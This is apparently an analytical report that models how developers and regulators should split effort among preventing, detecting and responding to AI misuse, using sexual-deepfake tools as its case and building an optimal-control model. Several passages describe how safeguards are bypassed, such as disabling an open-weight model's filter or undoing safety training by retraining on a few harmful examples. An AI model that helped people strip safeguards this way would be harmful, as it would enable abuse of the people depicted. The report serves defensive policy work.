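# Dividing safety effort over time between preventing, detecting and responding to AI misuse

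## What effort is being divided, and what is it meant to stop?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Developers and regulators can limit it by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them, watching for abuse, and responding when they find it. All of this takes staff, money and computing power, and nobody has enough to do all three fully. Deciding how to divide the effort, and how to change that division as a capability becomes common, is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing actions over time to minimize a total cost.

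Sexual deepfakes, meaning realistic sexual images or videos of real people who never agreed to them, show how such a capability spreads. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, describe early face-swapping tools that required technical skill, so few people made the images, mostly of famous women. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which turned a typed description into a near-photographic picture. Users could access it only through OpenAI's servers. The company had removed sexual images from the training data, and it blocked explicit requests and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

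Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model at home. The training data contained sexual material, and users could switch off the safety filter. Even so, most early abuse targeted celebrities. Then a new technique let people teach the model a face from a handful of photographs, and hobbyists began sharing small add-on files, each tuned to one person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found these in bulk on public model-sharing sites and noted that a good home computer can produce one in minutes. "Nudifier" apps followed, which need only one photograph and a click. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) describes test accounts for a 13-year-old boy that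 could download such apps from both companies' stores, even though the stores' rules forbid them. On the anonymous forum that Cui and colleagues studied in early 2026, most of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities.

### Misuse, spread and harm

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetence, as well as AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them, which is a separate problem with its own literature. They acknowledge that "harmful" is a value judgement and keep to cases that most people would condemn.

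Capability spread, written C, is the share of would-be misusers who can use the harmful capability at a given time, whether or not they do. For photorealistic sexual deepfakes, it was close to zero when only specialists could make them, and it has risen with each of the steps above. C also includes people with no skill of their own. On the forum in Cui and colleagues' study, a small core of producers makes images for whoever posts a request, so a requester effectively has the capability. One weakness of C is that it does not measure growth in the number of would-be misusers, and easy tools probably create new ones.

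The harm stock, H, is accumulated harm that is still doing damage, such as abusive images in circulation or hacked computers that nobody has repaired. A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the number of images online tonight, while a flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the number of images made each day. Suppose misusers post 100 images a day and platforms remove 5% of the circulating images each day. The stock settles at 2,000, where removals equal arrivals. Halving the number of new images eventually brings the stock down to 1,000. Doubling the removal rate does the same in about half the time, because faster removal also reduces the images already in circulation. If removal stopped altogether, even a large cut in new images would leave all the old ones online.

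### The three levers

"Lever" will mean one of three uses of effort: prevention, detection or response.

Prevention keeps the capability from misusers, and most of the work comes before release. In data filtering, the developer removes material that would teach the model the capability from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this for language models and knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using a very small part of the training computation. In safety training, the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, though this leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A developer can also withhold the weights and let people use the model only through an interface. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude 4 and GPT-5 among the models released this way, and DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 among those that anyone can download.

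Only the developer can do most of these things, though lawmakers can compel it to act. According to the European Commission's press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, nobody may now sell or use such systems in the EU. Prevention takes effort before any misuse has happened, so the developer has to guess what to prevent. That guess may be poor. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

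In return, the effect lasts, but only for that model. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late 2022, and Kamachee and colleagues found that people who wanted such images had little use for it. Those people could still use the 1.x versions, and the company's next major model seems to have gone back to unfiltered data. So the filter worked on that model but probably affected C much less, because C depends on every available model.

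Some preventive safeguards survive the release of a model's weights much better than others. Filtering pretraining data holds up best. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which undoing it took orders of magnitude more retraining than undoing other safeguards. However, *Deep Ignorance* reports that a filtered model can still use harmful knowledge that the user types into the prompt. Safety training holds up badly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that retraining on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

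Detection means monitoring what users do with a model and what appears in the outside world. The Forum's survey of safeguards, which covers weapons, hacking and autonomous AI rather than deepfakes, describes the usual tools. Classifiers, often smaller AI models, score requests and answers for signs of abuse. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, because someone can split a harmful task into parts that look innocent. Human reviewers handle the doubtful cases. Outside the AI companies, the British advertising regulator used its own automated monitoring to find social media adverts for apps that sexualise photographs of women, according to LBC's *Ads for AI apps banned for sexually explicit content and objectifying women*.

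Whoever runs the model has to pay for detection with every request, and coverage ends when they stop paying, though they keep the logs, known patterns and lists of suspect accounts. Keeping the weights private makes this kind of monitoring possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone does it well. In late December 2025, users of Grok, whose weights its developer xAI had not released, used its image-editing feature to make sexual images of real people on a huge scale. With open weights, nobody can monitor a model running on a stranger's computer, so misuse can be detected only from the traces it leaves in the outside world. Except where detection deters people, its value depends on what somebody does with the findings.

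Responding to misuse includes banning the account, withdrawing access, patching the model, taking down the images and repairing the damage. Many more organisations can act here, including social networks, app stores, payment companies and the police. In May 2026, the FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing a law that gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image and any known identical copies. Most of the effort of responding is spent case by case as harm occurs, and it increases with the amount of harm.

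Its effects are patchy. In May 2025 Civitai, the main site for sharing add-on files of this kind, banned models of real people. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and upload them to another site, Hugging Face, where some stayed up for months. When Apple and Google removed nudifier apps from their stores, the Tech Transparency Project found that the apps kept working on phones that already had them. Releasing a model's weights severely weakens the parts of response that depend on the developer. A ban doesn't stop someone with a private copy, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Takedown still works because it removes the images themselves, whichever model produced them.

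### Matching the levers to a model's life

It is safer to sort safety work by what it changes than by the stage at which it happens. Prevention changes C, detection changes what the defender knows, and response changes H or stops a known misuser from adding to it. Sorting by stage, with training as prevention, monitoring as detection, and deployment as the time for response, is simpler and right often enough to be useful, but it misclassifies restricted access in particular. A company checks identities and limits features while the model is in service, but this is prevention because it keeps the capability from misusers. Some work also fits more than one category. A classifier that blocks an answer before the user sees it detects and prevents in one step, and a patch that responds to one abuse prevents the next.

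| Measure | When or where the work happens | Lever | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training | Prevention | Mostly holds; retraining can undo it |
| Safety training | Training | Prevention | Cheap to remove |
| Withheld weights, vetted users | Release and deployment | Prevention | Gone |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Deployment | Detection, and prevention if they block | Users can leave them out |
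| Account monitoring | Deployment | Detection | Gone |
| Searching forums, adverts and app stores | Outside the developer | Detection | Still works |
| Account bans | Deployment | Response | No effect on private copies |
| Patches | Deployment, sometimes with new training | Response, then prevention | Users can ignore them |
| Takedown of images | Platforms | Response | Still works |

Anderljung and Hazell categorise defences differently. In their "Misuse Chain", someone acquires the capabilities, the misuse does harm by some route, and society then reacts. Defenders can intervene at each stage by modifying capabilities, mitigating harm or responding. Prevention matches the capabilities stage fairly well. They class takedown as mitigation and punishment as response, while both count as response here. They give detection no stage of its own and treat it as something that helps at other stages,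 for instance when a developer builds an invisible watermark into a model's pictures so that platforms can recognise them later.

### Why the levers compete, and why timing matters

Prevention, detection and response compete for some of the same resources. An engineer who is building training filters is not building classifiers, and classifiers use computing power and slow down every answer. The effort budget, B, is the total available at each moment for all three. Prevention and detection also both draw on users' limited patience. The Frontier Model Forum warns that heavily safety-trained models refuse legitimate medical questions and that sensitive classifiers block harmless requests.

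Anderljung and Hazell call this cost to legitimate users the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and propose a way to estimate it, as the product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

Suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and it does 200 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.2. A filter that fully blocks 80% of misuses and 4% of legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 20. The product is 4, so the filter averts four times as much harm as it destroys value. (One sentence in their paper inverts the definition of targetedness, but the formula fits the rest of the argument.) They expect interventions late in the chain to score better, because by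 then the defender can see what someone has made and how they used it. They think restricting capabilities is still right when later measures are too weak, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction barely affects legitimate use.

The formula doesn't account for time. It covers one intervention at one moment, but the number of misuses grows with C and some options expire. Nobody can recall published weights, so developers can withhold them only before release. Takedown becomes possible only once there are images to remove. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for policymakers, who may lock in useless measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

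Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that prevention is pointless once one unsafe model is in circulation. They argue that added friction reduces harm even when determined people can get round it. The Stable Diffusion episode only partly supports them, since the older models stayed popular. Video supports their argument better. Convincing video generators arrived years after the image models, as a new capability with its own C, which gave developers a second chance to filter and withhold. Several popular open-weight video models were released with little sign that their developers had taken that chance.

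Treating this effort as a single budget is a simplification, because the developer that filters data and the platform that removes images are usually separate organisations with their own budgets. The simplification fits a company that runs both a model and a social network, or a regulator deciding where to focus. Regulators disagree on where that should be. The new US duty concerns removal, but European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said when announcing the EU ban that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough".

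Anyone setting such a budget has to decide how much effort goes to each lever at each moment, and whether to run all three together or put everything into one and switch when conditions change. These decisions are harder when nobody can observe H. Bengio and colleagues report that there are no reliable figures on the extent of this abuse, partly because victims are reluctant to come forward, and Cui and colleagues add that images of private individuals are scattered and attract little public attention. A fall in reported images may therefore mean that fewer are circulating, or only that people have moved them somewhere more private.

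## How is the division written as an optimal-control problem?

Writing the division as an optimal-control problem requires equations for how C and H change, a limit on effort, and a total cost to minimise. No published model of AI misuse appears to combine prevention, detection and response in one such problem, so the benchmark model below is an original illustration that nobody has fitted to data. It uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy and measures time in years.

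### The benchmark model

The capability spreads according to

C′ = β(1 − a·p)·C·(1 − C)

Here C′ is the rate at which capability spread changes, and p is the effort going to prevention. The product C(1 − C) makes the capability spread like an infection. People who have it pass it to people who lack it, through forums, tutorials and shared files, so growth is slow at first, fastest when half of would-be misusers have the capability, and slow again once nearly all of them do. β sets the overall speed, and a is the fraction by which one unit of prevention cuts that speed.

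Researchers often model technology adoption as contagion. *Competition, Switching, and Control in Coupled Adoption-Opinion Dynamics* (Alutto, Dabbene and colleagues, 2026) describes people taking up a product after exposure to others who use it, at a rate that also depends on their opinion of it. Users in that model can become dissatisfied and switch to a rival product, whereas nobody in the benchmark gives up the capability.

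Harm follows

H′ = η(1 − b·d)·C − (δ + g·r)·H

The first term is new harm. Would-be misusers would add η units of harm a year if they all had the capability and nobody was watching. Each unit of detection effort, d, stops a fraction b of that harm, and b has to include the effect of some quick reaction to what the monitoring finds, such as blocking the request. The second term is harm that goes away. It does so by itself at rate δ, and each unit of response effort, r, raises the removal rate by g.

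The three efforts cannot be negative, and together they cannot exceed the budget:

p + d + r ≤ B

The planner chooses their paths from today until a horizon T so as to minimise

∫ e^(−ρt)·H dt, from t = 0 to t = T

The cost adds up the harm stock over the whole period, giving later harm less weight if the discount rate ρ is above zero. It doesn't include effort because the budget is already committed, and leaving some unspent saves nothing.

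| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Total effort available at each moment | 1 |
| β | Speed of spread without prevention | 1 |
| a | Cut in that speed per unit of prevention | 0.6 |
| η | New harm per year at C = 1 without detection | 1 |
| b | Share of new harm stopped per unit of detection | 0.5 |
| δ | Removal rate without response | 0.2 |
| g | Added removal rate per unit of response | 0.8 |

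With these values and no prevention, C rises from 0.1 to 0.8 in about 3.6 years. Putting the whole budget into prevention extends this to about nine years. Prevention here only delays the rise. It never takes the capability away from someone who has it, and C never falls.

### Shadow prices and Pontryagin's principle

A planner who always chose the effort that cuts harm fastest today would never choose prevention, because p doesn't appear in the equation for H′. Prevention reduces harm later, by making C smaller. The planner can't compare every possible schedule of effort, since there are infinitely many. In 1956 the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated a principle that replaces this search with a small choice at each moment. It gives each state a weight that measures how much a small change in that state would affect the planner's objective.

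The shadow price of harm, λH, is the future cost added by one more unit of H at a given moment. λC is the corresponding price for C, so raising C by 0.01 adds about 0.01·λC to the future cost. *The intuition behind optimal control as explained by Dorfman (1969)* (Texas A&M University, 2023) explains how the economist Robert Dorfman derived such prices by splitting the remaining time into a very short interval and everything after it. Dorfman was maximising the benefits from a stock of capital, but the same steps work for a stock of harm.

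Suppose there is one extra unit of harm now, and the short interval lasts Δ years. The unit adds Δ to the total cost during the interval. By the end of it, a fraction (δ + g·r)Δ of the unit has gone, and the rest carries whatever price holds from then on, discounted slightly. So

λH(now) = Δ + (1 − ρΔ)·(1 − (δ + g·r)Δ)·λH(Δ later)

Rearranging this and letting Δ shrink to zero gives the first shadow-price equation:

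λH′ = (ρ + δ + g·r)·λH − 1

An extra unit of C costs nothing directly. Over the interval it produces η(1 − b·d)Δ units of new harm, each of which costs λH. It also alters later spread. The slope of C(1 − C) is 1 − 2C, so by the end of the interval the extra unit has become 1 + β(1 − a·p)(1 − 2C)Δ units. The same rearrangement gives

λC′ = [ρ − β(1 − a·p)(1 − 2C)]·λC − η(1 − b·d)·λH

While C is below one half, any extra spread of the capability leads to further spread. Above one half, part of any increase fades over time, because the people who gained the capability early would soon have had it anyway.

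Harm after the horizon doesn't count, so an extra unit of either state at T costs nothing:

λC(T) = 0 and λH(T) = 0

The Texas A&M notes give a simple case in which a stock stays constant and each unit yields a steady benefit u. One more unit at time s is then worth (T − s)·u, which shrinks to zero at the horizon T. Harm that nobody removes or discounts behaves the same way. If each unit does 1 unit of damage per year, an extra unit adds 3 to total damage with three years left and 1 with one year left.

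The Hamiltonian brings these pieces together:

Hamiltonian = H + λC·C′ + λH·H′

The Hamiltonian is the harm being done now plus the effect on future harm of the changes now under way. By Pontryagin's principle, the best plan divides effort at every moment to minimize the Hamiltonian, given the shadow prices at that moment. The shadow-price equations can also be derived from the Hamiltonian, since λ′ for each state equals ρλ minus the Hamiltonian's derivative with respect to that state. Minimizing the Hamiltonian is necessary but not always sufficient, so finding the best plan may require comparing several that meet this condition.

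The best effort today depends on the prices, which in turn depend on future effort. The states have known values at the start and the prices at the end, so neither set of equations can be solved alone. Alutto and colleagues use a standard numerical method, the forward-backward sweep. It starts from a guessed plan, computes the states forwards from today and the prices backwards from T, revises the plan using the prices, and repeats until the plan stops changing.

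Disease researchers set up their problems in much the same way. *Syringe reuse in HCV transmission among people who inject drugs* (2026) concerns hepatitis C and has two controls, one that slows people's movement into a higher-risk group and one that speeds their return. Its shadow prices, one for each of four groups of people, are all zero at the final date. *Regional factors determine the feasibility of an elimination strategy* (2026) also uses two controls and minimises total infections.

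The hepatitis model has no fixed budget, and its cost term uses the square of each control, so a little effort adds almost nothing to the total and a lot adds a great deal. In the elimination model the controls enter the Hamiltonian linearly, as they do in the benchmark. Squared costs tend to favour mixing the controls, while linear effects tend to favour using one at a time. *I2E2S2R Rumor Spreading Model in Homogeneous Network with Hesitating and Forgetting Mechanisms* (2025) treats a rumour as the contagion and has four controls, including official statements and penalties for spreaders, each with its own cost weight.

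### What one more unit of effort is worth

The marginal value of a lever is the amount by which one more unit of effort on it lowers the Hamiltonian. A unit of prevention lowers C′ by a·β·C(1 − C), and each unit of C costs λC. Doing the same for the other two gives:

- Prevention: λC·a·β·C(1 − C)
- Detection: λH·b·η·C
- Response: λH·g·H

A lever's marginal value does not depend on how much effort it already receives, so the Hamiltonian is smallest when the entire budget goes to the lever with the highest marginal value, unless two levers tie for the highest.

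Response is worth more than detection whenever H/C exceeds b·η/g, which is 0.625 in the example, because both values contain λH and it cancels when they are compared. A planner who knew C and H could therefore choose between the two without a forecast. Prevention is harder to judge because its value depends on λC, which depends on what happens between now and the horizon.

Two situations show how far the comparison can move:

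| Situation | Prevention | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: C = 0.1, H = 0.05 | 0.054·λC | 0.05·λH | 0.04·λH |
| Late: C = 0.8, H = 1 | 0.096·λC | 0.4·λH | 0.8·λH |

In the early situation, detection is the strongest alternative to prevention. Prevention is the better choice if 0.054·λC is greater than 0.05·λH, that is, if λC exceeds about 0.93·λH. In the late situation, the strongest alternative is response, and prevention is the better choice only if λC exceeds about 8.3·λH.

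Prevention does badly in the late situation only partly because there is little spread left to slow. The number multiplying λC is higher at C = 0.8 than at C = 0.1, because the capability is spreading faster in absolute terms. But detection now has eight times as many capable misusers to work on, and response has twenty times as much harm to clear up. λC is also low relative to λH, since most of the remaining people will get the capability soon whatever happens. If all effort stays on response from then on, λC can never exceed 1.25·λH, however distant the horizon, and this is far below 8.3.

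### Prevention fades first as the horizon nears

Prevention works through a longer chain than the other levers. It lowers C, a lower C means less new harm, and less new harm gradually means a smaller stock. Each step needs time. Let s be the time left before the horizon. When s is small,

λH ≈ s and λC ≈ η(1 − b·d)·s²/2

Halving the time left therefore halves the value of detection and response but cuts the value of prevention to a quarter. All three values reach zero at T, but the value of prevention becomes negligible well before the other two.

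The effect is large even a few years before the horizon. The next table keeps the early situation, C = 0.1 and H = 0.05, and varies only the number of years left. Its prices are for a plan that spends everything on detection until the horizon, with no discounting.

| Years left | λH | λC | Value of prevention | Value of detection | Value of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
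| 2 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 3.60 | 0.194 | 0.113 | 0.090 |

Prevention becomes worth more than detection at a planning horizon of just over two years. A company planning one year ahead would value prevention less than half as much as detection, while an otherwise identical company planning three years ahead would put prevention first.

The choice of T therefore matters, and a budget cycle or a product's commercial life is a poor basis for it if the capability will outlast both. One remedy is to add a penalty to the objective for any spread and harm that remain at T. The shadow prices then end at values set by that penalty instead of at zero. Another is to set T very far in the future and discount later outcomes, although a high discount rate also gives less weight to prevention, whose benefits arrive last.

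A finite horizon is sometimes justified. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer, and serving customers. The danger is loss of human control over AI, not misuse, and the lab's division of computing power affects it only until development reaches a fixed endpoint. Gan finds that when the lab takes computing power for safety research from customers, it should do more of that research early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. A shadow price falls towards the horizon for the same reason. But Gan's horizon is a real event, and deepfake abuse has no comparable endpoint.

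### What the model leaves out

The model's most awkward omission is the period before release, when most prevention happens. If C starts at zero, the spread equation keeps it there, so the model can only begin once somebody has the capability. The equation also makes the capability spread smoothly. A developer that publishes an AI model's weights can give the capability to a large share of would-be misusers in a day, and no value of β describes that well.

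Prevention is also too short-lived in the benchmark. Data filtering keeps working after the effort ends, but p slows the spread only while the effort continues, so its only lasting benefit is a lower C. Making prevention durable would strengthen the case for doing it early.

The benchmark has no link between detection and response, but r should probably work better when d is high, because moderators cannot take down an image that nobody has found. It also assumes that response does not reduce new harm, although banning a productive misuser would. It leaves out the burden on legitimate users, changes in the number of would-be misusers, and any reaction by misusers to the defence.

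The planner is also assumed to see both C and H, which is unrealistic for H in particular, and each lever's last unit of effort is assumed to work as well as its first. Finally, a stock that builds up gradually suits frequent harms such as abusive images or hacked computers, but it's a bad description of a single attack with a biological weapon, because the main question there is whether the attack happens at all.

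### The nearest published models

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) comes closest. It models attackers who use AI agents against the financial system and whose capability grows over time. Prevention multiplies that growth rate by e^(−θP), where P is the amount of prevention built up and θ measures how well it works. This factor corresponds to (1 − a·p) in the benchmark, but P is a stock that lasts, which avoids one of the faults above. The defender can also remove a whole class of catastrophic actions, after which growing capability no longer helps an attacker in that class. Detection is a flow, so the defender pays continuously for the monitoring capacity it holds. The defender has no separate response lever, so the model cannot show when to shift effort from detection to response.

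Research on cyber defence has the opposite gap, covering repair well but usually leaving out the spread of a capability. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), a defender pays to find weaknesses in an AI system before an attack and to repair damage afterwards. The defender sets both rates once, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in. Depending on the costs, the defender should fund neither activity, one of them, or both. Majumdar and Chavan also find that faster repair can shorten break-ins without making them less likely. This matches the benchmark, where response clears harm but does not stop it from arriving.

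*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025) gives the defender a fixed budget. The defender first spends part of it on making computers harder to break into, then spends the rest on imperfect sensors and on cleaning up compromised computers. The paper groups detection and response together as "reactive" defence. The chance that an attacker gets into a computer is Y/(Y + X), where Y is the attacker's effort and X is the preventive effort on that computer. When X equals Y, the chance is one half. Doubling X lowers it to a third, and doubling X again lowers it to a fifth, so each extra unit of prevention achieves less than the one before. The model has only two stages, however, so it does not include a path of effort over time.

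Other work on AI misuse addresses different problems. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models regulators, AI companies and users who respond to rewards and punishments, but none of them divides a budget for effort. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks cyberattacks into steps and compares each step with and without help from a language model, so that defenders can concentrate on the bottlenecks. Estimates of that kind could eventually replace the benchmark's guessed values for a and b.

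### How large should the budget be?

The budget B is fixed in the benchmark. Adding one more unit of effort to it would be worth the highest of the three marginal values, but whether that justifies the expense depends on what else the money could do, which is outside the model.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tackles the question of total spending for a much more extreme danger, human extinction. Some of that danger is misuse, such as someone using AI to design a virus deadlier than smallpox, and some comes from a superintelligent AI itself. In his model, society chooses how much of its income to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-time risk at the end of a period. At the best level of spending,

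spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries deliberately low figures: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, based on the $10 million value of a life that US agencies commonly use. Multiplying these gives 1.8%.

The full calculation gives much larger answers. Its central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. If the risk is half as large, the best spending falls to 8.3%. If the danger is twenty years away instead of ten, the figure is 10.2%, because there are more years in which to spend.

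Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. The zero results came mostly from runs in which the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The best amount for any one danger therefore depends heavily on whether the available safety work is effective.

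Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly more but doubts that the usual value of a life predicts what countries will pay. She uses asteroid defence as a comparison, estimating that the United States spent about $3 billion, by a generous count, to reduce a very small risk to its population. That implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. She suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge and that countries may wait for others to pay, since everyone benefits when an asteroid misses. Her evidence concerns willingness to pay, and she allows that Jones may still be right about what countries ought to spend.

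Neither paper gives a budget for ordinary misuse. Changing one number would not adapt a calculation based on everyone dying to a serious but smaller harm such as deepfake abuse. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to everyday harms because it calculates how much a single firm should spend on protecting the AI systems it uses. Let m be AI capability multiplied by a measure of how costly a breach would be. If m is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing on AI-specific security. If m is higher, it should spend √m − 1 per unit of AI deployed, which is one unit of security at m = 4 and two at m = 9. This calculation counts only the firm's own losses. A regulator setting B for misuse would also have to count harm to people who never used the system, such as a woman whose photograph someone put into a nudifier app.

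## When should all effort go to one lever, and when should it be spread?

In the benchmark, the best plan puts the whole budget into one lever at a time because each lever has constant returns, meaning that each extra unit of effort achieves as much as the one before it. Real safety work often has diminishing returns. For example, account reviewers find the careless misusers in the first week and fewer misusers in later weeks. Whether a planner should concentrate effort or spread it depends largely on how fast returns diminish and on whether one lever needs another to work.

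### Constant and diminishing returns

Suppose the budget is one unit, and spending all of it would be worth 3 on prevention, 2 on detection or 1 on response. Under constant returns, a split is worth

3p + 2d + r

Moving a tenth of the budget from detection to prevention loses 0.2 and gains 0.3, however much has already moved, so the planner should put the whole budget into prevention. That allocation is worth 3, while an equal split among the three levers is worth only 2. If the ranking of the levers later changes, the whole budget moves to the new best lever, which makes this a bang-bang plan.

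Now suppose returns follow a square root, so that four times the effort on a lever achieves twice as much. A split is then worth

3√p + 2√d + √r

Putting the whole budget on one lever is still worth 3, 2 or 1, but each lever's marginal value now falls as effort on it rises. The marginal values are 3/(2√p) for prevention, 2/(2√d) for detection and 1/(2√r) for response. If one is higher than another, moving a little effort to the lever with the higher value increases the total, so all three are equal at the best split. That requires √p : √d : √r = 3 : 2 : 1, and squaring gives p : d : r = 9 : 4 : 1. Prevention therefore gets 64% of the budget, detection 29% and response 7%, and the plan is worth 3.74.

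A planner who misjudges how returns scale with effort loses value either way. Putting everything into prevention loses 20% of the achievable value if returns grow with the square root of effort, and using the 64/29/7 split loses 14% if returns are proportional to effort.

More generally, suppose a lever's value is v × effort^s, where v varies by lever and s is the same for all levers and between 0 and 1. The best share of effort for each lever is then proportional to v^(1/(1−s)).

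| s | Gain from doubling the effort on a lever | Prevention / detection / response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 98 / 2 / 0 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 88 / 12 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 64 / 29 / 7 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 54 / 32 / 14 |

Slightly diminishing returns therefore give nearly the same plan as constant returns. Only fairly strongly diminishing returns justify putting much effort into the weakest lever. The values 3, 2 and 1 would also change over time, as they do in Gan's model of computing power and in models of drug epidemics, and the shares of effort would change with them.

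### When a lever should get nothing

Square-root returns unrealistically make the first sliver of effort on a lever worth an unlimited amount per unit, so every lever always gets some effort. If that initial value per unit is limited, a lever can get no effort even though its returns diminish.

The firm in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* faces this situation. Let x be its spending on defence per unit of AI deployed, and let m, as before, be AI capability multiplied by how costly a breach would be. The expected loss per unit of AI is

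m/(1 + x)

One more unit of defence reduces this loss by m/(1 + x)² and costs 1, so the firm should keep buying until the reduction falls to 1. This gives the earlier rule that the firm should buy no defence when m is at most 1, and x = √m − 1 when m is higher.

Just above the threshold, the firm uses little defence, only 0.1 units when m is 1.21. When m is 4, one unit of defence halves the AI-related exposure, and the cost of defence plus remaining losses is 3, compared with 4 for an undefended firm. When m is 9, two units cut the exposure to a third and the total from 9 to 5. Below the threshold, the firm does nothing to defend against the extra exposure from AI, though this doesn't mean a breach of the whole firm is certain.

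The model puts monitoring, threat detection, incident response and access control into one defence budget, so it cannot say how to divide effort among them. But its curve can be borrowed for that purpose. Suppose the first bit of effort is worth 3 per unit on prevention, 2 on detection and 1 on response, and each marginal value then falls in proportion to 1/(1 + effort)². The best split now depends on the size of the budget:

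| Budget | Prevention / detection / response |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.22 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 65 / 35 / 0 |
| 3 | 50 / 35 / 15 |

Detection starts to receive effort at a budget of about 0.22, and response at about 1.15. A small regulator and a large platform could therefore agree on every other value and still be right to choose different plans, because their budgets differ. Majumdar and Chavan's defender faces similar thresholds.

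### When response depends on detection

So far each lever has worked on its own, as in the benchmark, but response often needs detection. The simplest way to write this dependence is to make their joint value

k·d·r

where k measures how well they work together. If either effort is zero, so is the value. Let R be the amount spent on the pair. The product d·r is largest when each gets half, so the pair is worth k·R²/4. Doubling R makes the pair worth four times as much.

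This changes the choice between the pair and prevention. Suppose prevention has constant returns and is worth v per unit. With R on the pair and the rest on prevention, the total is

v·(B − R) + k·R²/4

Plotted against R, this curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at one end. The planner should therefore put all effort into either prevention or the pair, and the pair is the better choice when B is greater than 4v/k.

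If v = 3 and k = 8, the threshold is a budget of 1.5. With a budget of 1, spending everything on prevention is worth 3, and spending everything on detection and response is worth 2. With a budget of 2, those values rise to 6 and 8, while splitting the budget equally between prevention and the detection-response pair is worth only 5. An organisation whose budget grows from just below 1.5 to just above it should therefore move all its spending from prevention to detection and response.

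Detection and response can be the best choice together even when each looks useless alone. If nobody is doing detection, an extra unit of response achieves nothing, and the same is true of detection if nobody is doing response. A planner who tests one lever at a time can therefore miss the best combination. A planner who uses Pontryagin's principle avoids this mistake by comparing whole combinations of effort.

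The product k·d·r overstates how much response depends on the defender's own detection, because victims and other users find some misuse themselves. If their reports are equivalent to f units of detection effort, the value becomes k·(f + d)·r. When f is no larger than R, the best split of R gives (R + f)/2 to response and (R − f)/2 to detection. With R = 1 and f = 0.4, response gets 70% and detection 30%. The US law requiring platforms to remove intimate images after a valid request relies on such reports.

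Returns to detection and response together must also level off eventually, because responders cannot remove more harm than exists. If doubling both efforts only doubled what they achieved, the budget threshold would disappear. All effort would still go either to prevention or to detection and response together, whichever was worth more per unit of effort.

### Ties, singular arcs and switching

When returns are constant and two levers are equally valuable, minimizing the Hamiltonian does not determine how to split effort between them. Usually the tie lasts only an instant. In the benchmark, detection and response tie when H/C, the ratio of harm to capability spread, is 0.625. If they share the whole budget at that moment, harm grows at 60% a year under any split, so adjusting the split cannot keep them tied. Capability spread grows at 1 − C, which is 80% a year when C is 0.2 and 40% when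 C is 0.6, so the two rates match only at C = 0.4. If the tie occurs after C passes 0.4, harm is growing faster than capability spread, and the budget moves from detection to response.

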